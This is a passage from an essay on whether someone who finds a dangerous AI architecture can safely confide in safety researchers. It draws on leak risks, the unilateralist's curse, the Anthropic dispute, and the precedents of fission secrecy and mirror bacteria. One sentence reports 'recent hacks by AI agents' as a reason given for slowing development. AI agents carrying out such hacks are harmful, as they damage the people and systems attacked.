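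A hint is much less useful if it doesn't indicate where to look. A builder learns almost nothing from hearing that someone has found a dangerous design. Outsiders learned a little more from the name Q*, but many guessed wrongly at what it meant. But small additions can help a lot. In the earlier example of a design that requires three unusual choices, a hint that reveals one of them would raise the share of researchers who make all three from one in a thousand to one in a hundred.

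Confidants can give such hints without saying anything about the idea. A well-known safety researcher who suddenly starts asking about a neglected kind of memory system, or stops publishing on it, may attract notice. In 1942 a Soviet physicist noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and drew conclusions from that. Builders will take hints most seriously from the people best able to assess an architecture, because those people are credible.

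People can also gain status by hinting that they know a secret. Bergman studied a Swedish forum thread in which more than 500 people had spent over 16 years discussing the location of a secret government bunker. A small core of users kept their standing by implying that they knew the location but refusing to reveal it, since anyone who revealed it would no longer be special. This is only one thread, and Bergman did not check whether any of them really knew. The same incentive might lead a confidant to keep an architecture's details secret but hint that it exists. Such hints are harmless when everyone already suspects the bunker exists, but they are riskier for an idea protected mainly by the fact that nobody is looking for it.

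### Do safety researchers leak less than other people?

Safety researchers are probably unusually discreet. Many already believe that some ideas are dangerous to spread, and people such as Ozyrus and Seth Herd held back their own without being asked. The field is also small, so a researcher who betrayed a confidence might stop hearing about unpublished work. Cowan's figures offer some indirect support, since people were much less likely to pass on news of an abortion than of a miscarriage, apparently because confidants take more care when they can see that talking would do harm.

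But a small field also makes a secret harder to keep. *The benefits and burdens of keeping others' secrets* (Slepian and Greenaway, 2018) found that the more a secret overlapped with a person's own social network, the more often they had to conceal it and the more it burdened them. A safety researcher who knows about a dangerous architecture might have to avoid mentioning it at conferences and in many conversations with colleagues. Nguyen and Slepian think this sort of burden could make people more likely to reveal a secret, but nobody has established that it does.

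The more serious worry is that safety researchers may leak on principle. Someone who chose their career to prevent a disaster may feel that their duty to warn the public outweighs a promise to one person. The recent disclosures from AI companies make this hard to dismiss. Such a person also has less reason than a gossip to fear for their reputation, because colleagues may admire a whistleblower.

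Safety researchers are therefore probably less likely than other people to leak the idea through carelessness or for money, but more likely to leak it deliberately, to warn someone. Such a warning may be worse for the discoverer than a careless remark to a friend, who may not understand it or care, because it goes to a manager, an official or a reporter, who will ask what exactly is dangerous.

The danger of a deliberate warning also changes over time. While nobody is building the architecture, a confidant has little reason to warn anyone and good reason not to. If they hear that a company has started work on it, they may begin to feel complicit if they stay silent. A warning would then reveal little to that company, which already has the idea, but all its rivals may learn from the warning that the idea is worth copying.

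## Which safety researchers can be trusted with it

A researcher may keep a secret perfectly but misjudge whether the design works, or understand it at once and start building it. A discoverer choosing a confidant has at least five things to find out, and someone can fail on any one of them while doing well on the rest:

- Can they judge the idea? A specialist in AI treaties may be discreet and have nothing to gain, but be unable to tell a working architecture from a broken one. Their assurance that it will never work would be worth little.
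- Will they keep it to themselves? An excellent engineer may mention it to a former colleague over dinner, or let it out by any of the other routes already described.
- Do they share the discoverer's view of what is dangerous? Someone whose main fear is that China will build powerful AI first may hear about the design and conclude that an American company should build it immediately.
- Does their employer gain from it? A safety researcher who owns shares in an AI company may honestly believe that this company would handle the design more carefully than anyone else.
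- Could they build it? A researcher with a large computing budget may run a test to see whether the idea works, and end up with a working system.

Few people will meet all five requirements. If a candidate has an 80% chance of meeting each one, and these chances are independent, the chance of meeting all five is 33%. In practice the requirements also conflict. The people best able to judge an architecture often train large models for a living, so they could build it themselves. And whoever is best placed to talk a company out of building it usually works for that company.

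The discoverer has to decide which of a researcher's failings matter for the job. A retired professor with no computing budget might be ideal for checking feasibility. A researcher who will argue with a company's management needs access to it, so the discoverer probably has to accept that the researcher's employer could profit from the idea.

### Different ideas of alignment

The person who warned Ozyrus in 2021 that secrets don't last also warned that it isn't enough for confidants to be useful, responsible, competent and well-meaning. That person called alignment "a very vague concept" and said the AI safety crowd probably included people whose views didn't match Ozyrus's. A discoverer may have to work out whether a confidant means the same thing by "aligned" and would try to achieve it in the same way.

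For example, a confidant may think an AI system is aligned if it reliably follows the instructions of whoever runs it. Once they have a method for making it do so, they will consider the architecture safe and see no reason to keep it from a company. But a discoverer who fears that a government could use an obedient AI to seize power will think the method makes things worse. The confidant is neither careless nor dishonest, so a colleague's reference would not reveal the problem.

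A discoverer will find it hard to test for this by disclosing a little at a time because, according to the same reply, advisers without full information will probably give wrong advice. The discoverer can learn something beforehand by reading a researcher's published work or asking who they think should build AGI, if anyone. But one LessWrong commenter noticed that many people revise their ideas about AI risk with each round of news, so a confidant who agrees with the discoverer now may not agree a few months later.

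### How far safety researchers and builders overlap

Another LessWrong user, who hoped to find a path to AGI, planned to take any promising results to trusted people "such as Eliezer Yudkowsky/MIRI/OpenAI" and ask for help making the system safe. Following this plan would have meant telling OpenAI, which is trying to build superintelligence, as well as Yudkowsky and MIRI, who want nobody to build it.

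The mistake is understandable, because people who were worried about AI helped to start the leading companies. Shane Legg was writing about the dangers of superintelligence before he co-founded DeepMind. OpenAI began as a non-profit whose founders had warned publicly about advanced AI. Anthropic's seven co-founders all came from OpenAI and, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, said they had left to build a safety-first company. They also believed that leading on safety required building advanced models.

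The leaders of all three companies later signed the same warning. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI signed it, according to The Verge's *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’*. So did four of Anthropic's founders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). A discoverer who trusted people because they feared extinction would have had to trust the heads of the three companies most likely to build the design.

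Many of their employees are worried too. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people had signed a public statement by staff of the leading AI companies, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google, according to a copy of the list saved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Far fewer had endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it was safe and the public wanted it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current staff from Anthropic, five from Google DeepMind and four from OpenAI, and no leaders from any of the three. Some of the difference may come from changing opinions, since the counts are nine months apart, but it suggests that many insiders who want AI companies to be careful don't want them to stop.

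Critics think that people like these have mostly sped AI up. One critic, posting on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible and supply much of the AI safety field, argued that Anthropic's founders sped it up twice, first by scaling up OpenAI's GPT models in the name of safety and then by starting a rival that competed on ability. The critic thought nothing they did afterwards could make up for the lost time, but admitted that the post was not a balanced analysis. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told the commentator Liron Shapira in an interview, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." Elmore called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had recently joined the company, a sellout.

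*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate in which Shapira made a subtler criticism. Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees were sincerely worried, but thought their sincerity helped everybody else justify building AI, since it must be fine if people this concerned are doing it. The other debater, Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, thought the company was well placed to deal with the safety problem, though he would have preferred that nobody work towards superintelligence.

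The case for trusting insiders is that they can act on a warning and outsiders usually can't. In another forum debate, a defender of safety jobs at AI companies argued that somebody needs to know what the companies are doing, even if they can't stop it, and expected engineers to take the risks more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who was worried. Employees can also object in writing, blow the whistle, or be there to act if the company's internal politics change. A critic replied that if these employees weren't already resisting, it was unclear when they would.

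One insider did soon have a visible effect. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI, his former employer, of gambling with people's lives. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), this prompted Amodei and other chief executives to call for a slowdown. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* dates Amodei's call to 12 September, four days later. Amodei gave other reasons, including AI's growing ability to build its successors and recent hacks by AI agents. Coxon also got this response by going public, which a researcher who has promised secrecy can't do.

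Coxon's career also shows why a discoverer should ask about a researcher's beliefs and interests separately. He had spent three years at OpenAI working on pre-training, the stage in which models absorb vast amounts of data, and still owned shares in the company when he denounced it. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he called the shares "blood money" but at first meant to keep them, and only promised to give their value to AI safety organisations after people ridiculed him.

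If an insider's company already has the idea, a discoverer gives little away by warning the insider. Whether the company has it therefore matters more to the discoverer than whether safety-minded founders sped up AI in the past.

### The dispute over Anthropic

Some people would tell a safety researcher at Anthropic before anyone else, while others would avoid the company. The disagreement became public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when CAIS released a statement against the company. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes the statement's main charge, that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The statement concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". CAIS also published the 2023 warning that four of Anthropic's founders signed.

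At least 80 prominent people signed at first. In *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety later counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signers included Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and entrepreneurs who want AI to advance faster. Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) notes that one signer, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI, a competitor.

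Much of the criticism concerned a promise that Anthropic made in 2023 and broke in February 2026. It had promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections, even if that meant pausing while rivals went ahead. Under the new policy, it would consider delaying if it was in the lead and judged that going on would materially raise the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections could set the pace. This is a problem for a discoverer who wants unconditional secrecy, because a confidant who accepts that reasoning might keep the secret only until a rival seemed close to the same design.

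The National received no immediate comment from Anthropic, but Amodei had explained the company's position in October, in a reply to a different critic. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes the full reply. His strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises the industry's standard by showing that AI can be built responsibly. He thinks this works much better if the company is at the frontier. As evidence of good faith, he listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, such as holding back its first Mythos-class models from general release from February until June, when it had better safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. He agreed that some of the actions the critic listed were mistakes.

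Evan Hubinger, a safety team lead at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Davis, in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, quotes him as saying that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Someone this candid might be a very good judge of a dangerous architecture, but he would be advising the discoverer as an employee of a company that wants to be at the frontier.

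Researchers outside the companies may still depend on them. CAIS claims that Anthropic's leaders built most of the AI safety field and are roughly its only funders, so researchers hesitate to criticise the company for fear of losing grants or jobs. CAIS is an opponent of the company and made this claim during a campaign, and "roughly its only funders" sounds exaggerated. But Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, also said that some organisations privately agreed with the statement and would not sign it because they feared damaging relationships or funding. A discoverer should therefore ask who funds a confidant's work as well as who employs them.

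The dispute shows that experienced safety researchers, all of whom fear advanced AI, can disagree about whether Anthropic makes the world safer. No list of approved confidants would satisfy them all. But the dispute is about the company's strategy, and it provides no evidence that Anthropic's employees are worse than other people at keeping a promise to a friend. The 2021 reply to Ozyrus called rules such as "try to tell this kind of people" a last resort, for when a discoverer can't think through the particular case.

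### The unilateralist's curse among confidants

Even if every confidant is competent and well-meaning, a large enough group will probably include somebody who makes a serious mistake. Suppose each of ten confidants has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to act, perhaps by publishing the idea, telling an employer or building a prototype. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

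1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 = 40%

If each confidant independently has a 5% chance of sharing the secret, the chance that at least one does is 23% with five confidants and 64% with 20. To keep that chance below 10% with ten confidants, each could have only about a 1% chance of sharing it. The unilateralist's curse, which made the discoverer's own decision to share unreliable, applies again to everyone who hears the secret.

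Bostrom and colleagues compare the curse with a familiar result about juries. If people are more often right than wrong and make independent errors, the average of their opinions gets more accurate as the group grows, while the most extreme opinion gets less accurate. Ten confidants can therefore give better advice than two if they pool their judgments, but they can also be more dangerous if each acts alone. The physicists who disagreed about keeping fission research secret in 1939 faced the same problem.

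Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. People can share their information and reasoning to try to agree, though they may still disagree, and sometimes the dispute is about whether to share the information at all. They can correct their own estimates by assuming they are the most optimistic person in the group and asking whether acting would still look wise. For example, a confidant who is about to warn a newspaper would ask why the other nine haven't. Or they can keep their opinions but leave the decision to others, for instance through existing rules or a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, each person can imagine one and act only if they expect most of the others to approve.

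Letting one person decide for the group would lift the unilateralist's curse, even if that person were chosen arbitrarily, such as for being the tallest, because only one person's errors would then count. Among confidants, the obvious choice is the discoverer. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that letting the tallest person decide gives no protection against that person's own biases. The same applies to the discoverer, and someone who thinks they have found a route to AGI may have many biases.

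A rule that prevents bad actions also prevents good ones. The table continues the example of ten confidants. Its last column shows a case in which acting is right, perhaps because a company is about to release the system without safeguards, and each confidant has a 50% chance of realising that they should act.

| Rule | Chance that somebody acts when they shouldn't | Chance that somebody acts when they should |
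|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 40% | 99.9% |
| Two people must agree | 9% | 99% |
| A majority must agree | under 0.001% | 38% |
| The discoverer decides | 5% | 50% |

With these numbers, asking each confidant to get another's agreement before acting removes most of the danger and has very little downside. The real benefit would be smaller, because friends who read the same forums make the same mistakes and a determined person can persuade a colleague. Confidants would also need to know who the others are, which makes it easier for them to consult but also means a single breach could expose them all.

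Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, is a difficult case for Bostrom and colleagues. Most people with clearance to read the documents presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against Ellsberg. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, such as members of the public, who might have wanted to know. They also suspect that people are more likely to remember lone dissenters who turned out to be right than those who did damage.

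Deciding who votes is especially difficult in AI. Bostrom and colleagues considered limiting the vote to people able to take the action, but noticed that this leaves out anyone who never acquired the ability because they thought the action was wrong. A vote among people who could build a dangerous architecture would exclude the researchers who stayed away from AI companies on principle. They also saw reasons to exclude anyone who intends to go ahead however the vote turns out.

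An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) raised another objection, which is that learning to act together mainly helps groups that are already powerful. Its example was a cartel of mafia bosses, which is less dangerous to everyone else if any of the bosses might leave. If five confidants at the same AI company agreed to act only by majority, they would be better at keeping the design from rivals, but also at keeping its dangers from the public.

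The post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse depends on how people reason rather than being a flaw in collective action as such, since people who allow for their own fallibility become much more cautious. Bostrom and colleagues largely agree, but doubt that real people can do the calculation. A discoverer can at least ask a potential confidant what they did when most of their colleagues disagreed with them about a past decision.

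### A norm for ideas that others think are dangerous

A LessWrong post proposed that safety researchers not share information that would be an exfohazard (dangerous to spread) if the person who told them is right about AI risk, even if they think that person's fears are silly. Researchers have very different beliefs about how AI could cause a disaster, and the view closest to the truth probably looks unconvincing to nearly everyone who doesn't hold it. If researchers feel free to repeat whatever their own view implies is harmless, they will sooner or later repeat something dangerous, unless people stop confiding in anyone who disagrees with them.

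Without an exception, the rule would let anyone silence anyone. In the post's example, a stranger announces in the street that birds are an exfohazard, and the listener could then never mention birds again. The rule therefore exempts anything the listener already knew or later discovers independently. The author also suggested a more exact version, in which people who are told an idea must keep it secret until the date they would have learned it without being told, so someone who would have worked it out in a week has to keep quiet for only a week.

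Some readers thought this added nothing to the ordinary duty to keep a secret. The author replied that people treat the two differently. Listeners accept that a personal secret isn't theirs to reveal because it belongs to the person who confided it. But a dangerous idea seems to be secret because it is dangerous, so a confidant who disagrees that it is dangerous may think the promise no longer applies. That is plausible, and it is a good reason for a discoverer to ask confidants to agree to the rule before describing the architecture.

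The escape clause is the weak point, because nobody can know when they would have had an idea that they have already been told, and most people will guess too early. The author admitted that a confided idea might also half-consciously steer a researcher's work until they "discovered" it and felt free to publish. The rule covers only telling people, so a confidant could obey it and still use the idea to speed up their own AI research, as the author also conceded.

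In the 2021 thread, another commenter suggested a more theoretical reason to trust people with different goals. Someone known to exploit secrets will hear fewer of them, so under some theories of rational choice, even a person who wants "to make everyone ponies" benefits from being someone who never makes others regret confiding in them. Someone replied that this works only if the confidant believes the theory, applies it to this case and acts on it. A discoverer who can't check any of that should rely on the confidant's record instead.

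### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Even colleagues working on the same problem can disagree about what counts as a secret. In April 2024 Woo and Palazzolo, citing a person with knowledge of the situation, reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, and the other was Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* noted that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman a few months earlier.

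Aschenbrenner gave his account on a podcast that June. He said he had written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures AGI would require. NDTV quoted him as saying, "I shared that with three external researchers for feedback. That's the leak." He said he had removed the confidential material first. According to *The Right to Warn*, a detailed discussion of the case, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI in 2027–2028. Aschenbrenner answered that this was already his team's publicly stated timetable.

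OpenAI considered the document sensitive and accused Aschenbrenner of not being forthcoming during its investigation. He replied that he hadn't remembered everyone he had shared it with, and that the company could easily look this up because it was a Google document. He thinks the leak was not the only reason he was fired. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that he had earlier received a formal warning after sending the board a memo about weak security, and that OpenAI told him this was a reason for his dismissal. OpenAI also questioned him about his team's loyalty to the company.

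Most of these details, including OpenAI's side of the argument, come from Aschenbrenner, so it is hard to tell how much the document mattered compared with the memo or the power struggle. On either account, he did roughly what Ozyrus had proposed: he showed a few safety researchers something in confidence to get their opinion. He thought he had removed everything secret, but his employer disagreed. If a confidant likewise decided that a description of an architecture was safe to share, the discoverer might never learn that it had been shared, and would have no document history showing who had read it.

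Two months after leaving OpenAI, Aschenbrenner published a widely read manifesto on the future of AI, and by October 2025 he was running a $1.5 billion investment fund based on its ideas, according to Fortune (2025). Nothing suggests he misused anyone's secrets. But a discoverer who had checked in early 2024 whether he stood to gain from faster AI would have needed to check again a year later.

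## Two precedents: nuclear fission and mirror bacteria

Scientists have shared dangerous ideas in confidence before. In 1939 a few physicists tried to keep their work on nuclear fission from Nazi Germany, and a private warning from them helped start the project that built the atomic bomb. Between 2022 and 2024, biologists privately discussed whether mirror bacteria, which some of them hoped to create, could kill much of life on Earth. Nobody has created mirror bacteria, and several scientists who had wanted to now argue against it.

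### Szilard's plan to keep fission quiet

Fission is the splitting of an atom's nucleus. A neutron, one of the particles that make up nuclei, can split a uranium nucleus and release energy. If each split frees enough neutrons to split other nuclei, a chain reaction follows, which can supply the energy for a power station or a bomb.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history based on the physicists' letters and interviews, describes how Szilard tried to control the idea. He patented it, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that only nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should see dangerous results. Britain's leading physicists thought the reaction wouldn't work, and they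 were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. They also suspected he was after money.

News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard, who had moved there, took his worries to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down something that would probably never happen, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that it would.

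On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris. In his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he suggested that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately, and publish nothing if fission turned out to release neutrons. He promised in the letter to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission work but not secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed that Szilard had given up on the idea.

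In mid-March Joliot, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. They believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question, but according to Weart, only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment.

The Columbia physicists had found the neutrons too, and estimated that each fission released about two. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later, Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to keep the results secret. Fermi thought scientists had a basic duty to publish, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. When he heard about the French paper, he decided there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a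 chain reaction was possible.

On 31 March Szilard and the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, doubted the plan would work but agreed to it.

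The French refused. They called the proposal very reasonable but too late, citing an American news release about the Washington group's work. The release actually concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron, but a later one had wrongly said that the Washington group had beaten the French to their discovery. They also had reasons of their own:

- Joliot believed in open international science.
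- The team needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, which seemed much closer than a bomb.
- The proposal appeared to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They might have found it more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written.
- They doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands.

One refusal ended the plan, which fits the unilateralist's curse. Columbia released its papers. On 22 April, *Nature* published the French team's estimate that each fission frees between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Weart thinks that the paper may have prompted similar letters in the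 Soviet Union.

He also thinks Szilard came "within an inch of success". That may overstate how close he came, since Fermi, Bohr and the French all expected the results to get out anyway. But he mentions no leak by anyone who had agreed to the plan. The damage came from a group that had never promised to keep quiet and had heard about the danger in a letter too tentative to persuade it.

### The papers that physicists withheld

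After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but American scientists mostly continued. Szilard first tried to hold back the papers he could influence, starting with his own.

| Date | What the work showed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| March 1939 | Fission releases neutrons (Joliot's group) | Published |
| March 1939 | Each fission releases about two (Columbia) | Delayed, then published in April |
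| April 1939 | Each fission releases three or four (Joliot's group) | Published |
| February 1940 | A nuclear reactor could probably work (Szilard) | Withheld |
| Spring 1940 | Carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow them down (Anderson and Fermi) | Withheld |
| May 1940 | A reactor could make a new element that would also undergo fission (Turner) | Withheld |
| June 1940 | Uranium hit by neutrons turns into neptunium, the first step towards that element (McMillan and Abelson) | Published |

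The carbon result was probably the most valuable. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish it, Fermi lost his temper, and kept it secret only after George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him to. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of. Weart suggests that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Secrecy can't fully explain Germany's failure to build a bomb, though, because Germany never committed the industrial resources that one would have required.

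The new element was plutonium. Louis Turner did not realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb, and Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson did not connect their discovery with fission. People may not recognise that information they hold is dangerous, so a discoverer who tells only a few confidants can't count on everyone else to keep related findings private.

The protests over McMillan and Abelson's paper helped bring about restrictions on publishing fission research. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit, without government involvement, wrote to journal editors and proposed that they send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee would share sensitive papers with a limited number of researchers, and Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within a few weeks, the committee controlled publication on fission throughout the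 United States.

Breit succeeded 16 months after Szilard first wrote to Joliot. By then France was falling, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Nearly all important American physics papers also passed through one journal, and Breit offered authors eventual credit, which mattered most to young scientists. Szilard had even suggested paying physicists who were not yet established for the papers they held back.

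Fermi resisted secrecy for over a year, although Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account from 1945, lists him among the foreign-born physicists behind the early efforts to restrict publication and get government support. He still abided by secrecy when colleagues asked him to. Someone who discovers a dangerous AI architecture might do well to confide in a researcher who, like Fermi, will honour a majority decision even when he thinks it absurd.

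### The warning to Roosevelt

Szilard wanted the United States to work on fission while he was trying to keep it from Germany. According to *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, he proposed and drafted the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. The letter warned President Franklin Roosevelt about German research and urged an American response. Szilard chose Einstein partly because Roosevelt knew of him. He also believed that most scientists' real fear was making fools of themselves.

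Roosevelt received the letter in October and set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, which did little at first. A different private warning did more to convince governments that a bomb was practical. In the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of a rare form of uranium. They confidentially told the British government, which passed their conclusions to the Americans in 1941. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, began the following year.

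The Einstein letter was therefore one cause among several, but it put fission on the American government's agenda two years before the country entered the war. Private disclosure probably made the bomb more likely to be built by 1945. Szilard would have accepted this, because he thought Germany might otherwise build one first. Germany surrendered in May 1945 without coming close to a bomb, and the American project continued.

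That summer Szilard organised a petition asking President Harry Truman to consider the morality of using the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, and the military did all they could to keep it from reaching Truman. The United States then dropped the bomb on Japan, although Japan had not been the reason for Szilard's warning. By confiding in a government that could build the weapon, he had given up any control over its use.

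### How the Soviet Union found out

In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov was a lieutenant in the Red Army. Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, says that he came across recent foreign journals that year and found no articles on nuclear subjects. He had helped to discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, so he knew who should have been publishing. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build its own.

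Flerov's inference was correct and probably helped to start the Soviet programme, but Stalin had better evidence from spies, and Flerov's letter is sometimes given too much credit. Maslov had proposed military work on fission more than a year before Flerov's letter, relying largely on papers published abroad (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). Soviet spies reported on the British and American projects soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, and Högselius and Klüppelberg say in *Bomb geographies* that these reports made the Kremlin more interested in its own nuclear scientists. The Wilson Center credits both scientists and spies with the small programme that Stalin started in late 1942 or early 1943.

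Flerov could draw this conclusion only because physicists had been publishing so much about fission. Outsiders would learn nothing from silence about an architecture that nobody had discussed. They might learn more if several leading researchers suddenly stopped writing about a design with a public history, such as recurrent depth. But AI companies already keep much of their architecture work private, which makes any one silence harder to interpret.

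The Soviet Union got its most useful information from inside the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and Communist who had fled to Britain, joined the British bomb effort in 1941 and soon began passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. British officials had cleared him for secret work despite reports about his politics. In 1944 he went to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, and in 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

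Theodore Hall was 18 when Los Alamos recruited him from Harvard. In October 1944, while on leave in New York, he approached the Soviets himself. He later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. As far as anyone knows, neither man knew about the other, so Soviet scientists could compare two independent reports.

The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American plutonium design. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II* argues that the bomb's use in Japan also compelled Moscow to step up its research and its spying.

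Fuchs and Hall each believed that the world would be better off if the Soviet Union had the bomb too, and neither spied mainly for money. Background checks and armed guards did not stop them, and a discoverer who relies on five friends' promise to keep the secret has much less protection. But Los Alamos employed thousands of people, and a small group of confidants is less likely to include someone who reaches the same conclusion as Hall.

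### What mirror bacteria are

Many of the molecules in living things can take two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds DNA from right-handed parts and proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because every molecule would have to flip at once, but scientists might eventually assemble one in a laboratory.

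On its own, a mirror bacterium would work exactly like the ordinary bacterium it was copied from. The danger comes from how it would interact with other organisms. Immune systems detect invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, and much of this detection would probably fail. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It would find less food than ordinary bacteria, but it could still grow on nutrients that have no handedness.

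Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They did not think engineered weaknesses would make the bacteria safe, because another scientist could remove those weaknesses. Drugs or resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them worldwide.

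### How the group worked before publishing

The idea of mirror bacteria was never secret. Chemists made the first mirror-image protein in 1992, and others briefly warned about mirror organisms soon afterwards. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, quotes John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who attended, as saying that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. The foundation later funded a team that included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota. Zadeh, in *The Doomsday Organism*, puts the grants at about $4 million.

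Meanwhile, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, was becoming worried. Accounts differ on who raised the issue first. Zimmer (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that Esvelt took his concerns to biosecurity experts at Open Philanthropy, but Ornes says somebody there had already suggested the subject. Ornes also says Open Philanthropy began funding Esvelt's biosecurity work in 2019.

In February 2022 Esvelt described the problem over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford specialist in microbes and infectious disease, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman couldn't find a flaw in the argument, and neither could the leading ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists he began asking. Relman then worked with the chemist Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate, and a group that included Adamala.

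By late 2023 these conversations had become a systematic attempt to disprove the danger. The group brought in plant scientists and evolutionary biologists as well as people who had hoped to make mirror cells. Several were sceptical at first. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, assumed that antibodies could recognise any shape until he considered the steps the body must take before it can start making them. Vaughn Cooper, a microbiologist in the group, told Zimmer that they had all done their best to "shoot it down" and had failed.

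In early 2024 Relman and a colleague from Open Philanthropy visited Glass, who said he felt increasingly ill as they went through the arguments. Adamala and her colleagues decided to abandon their own work on mirror cells. This is the best outcome a discoverer could hope for from private disclosure, because the people most likely to build mirror cells chose not to.

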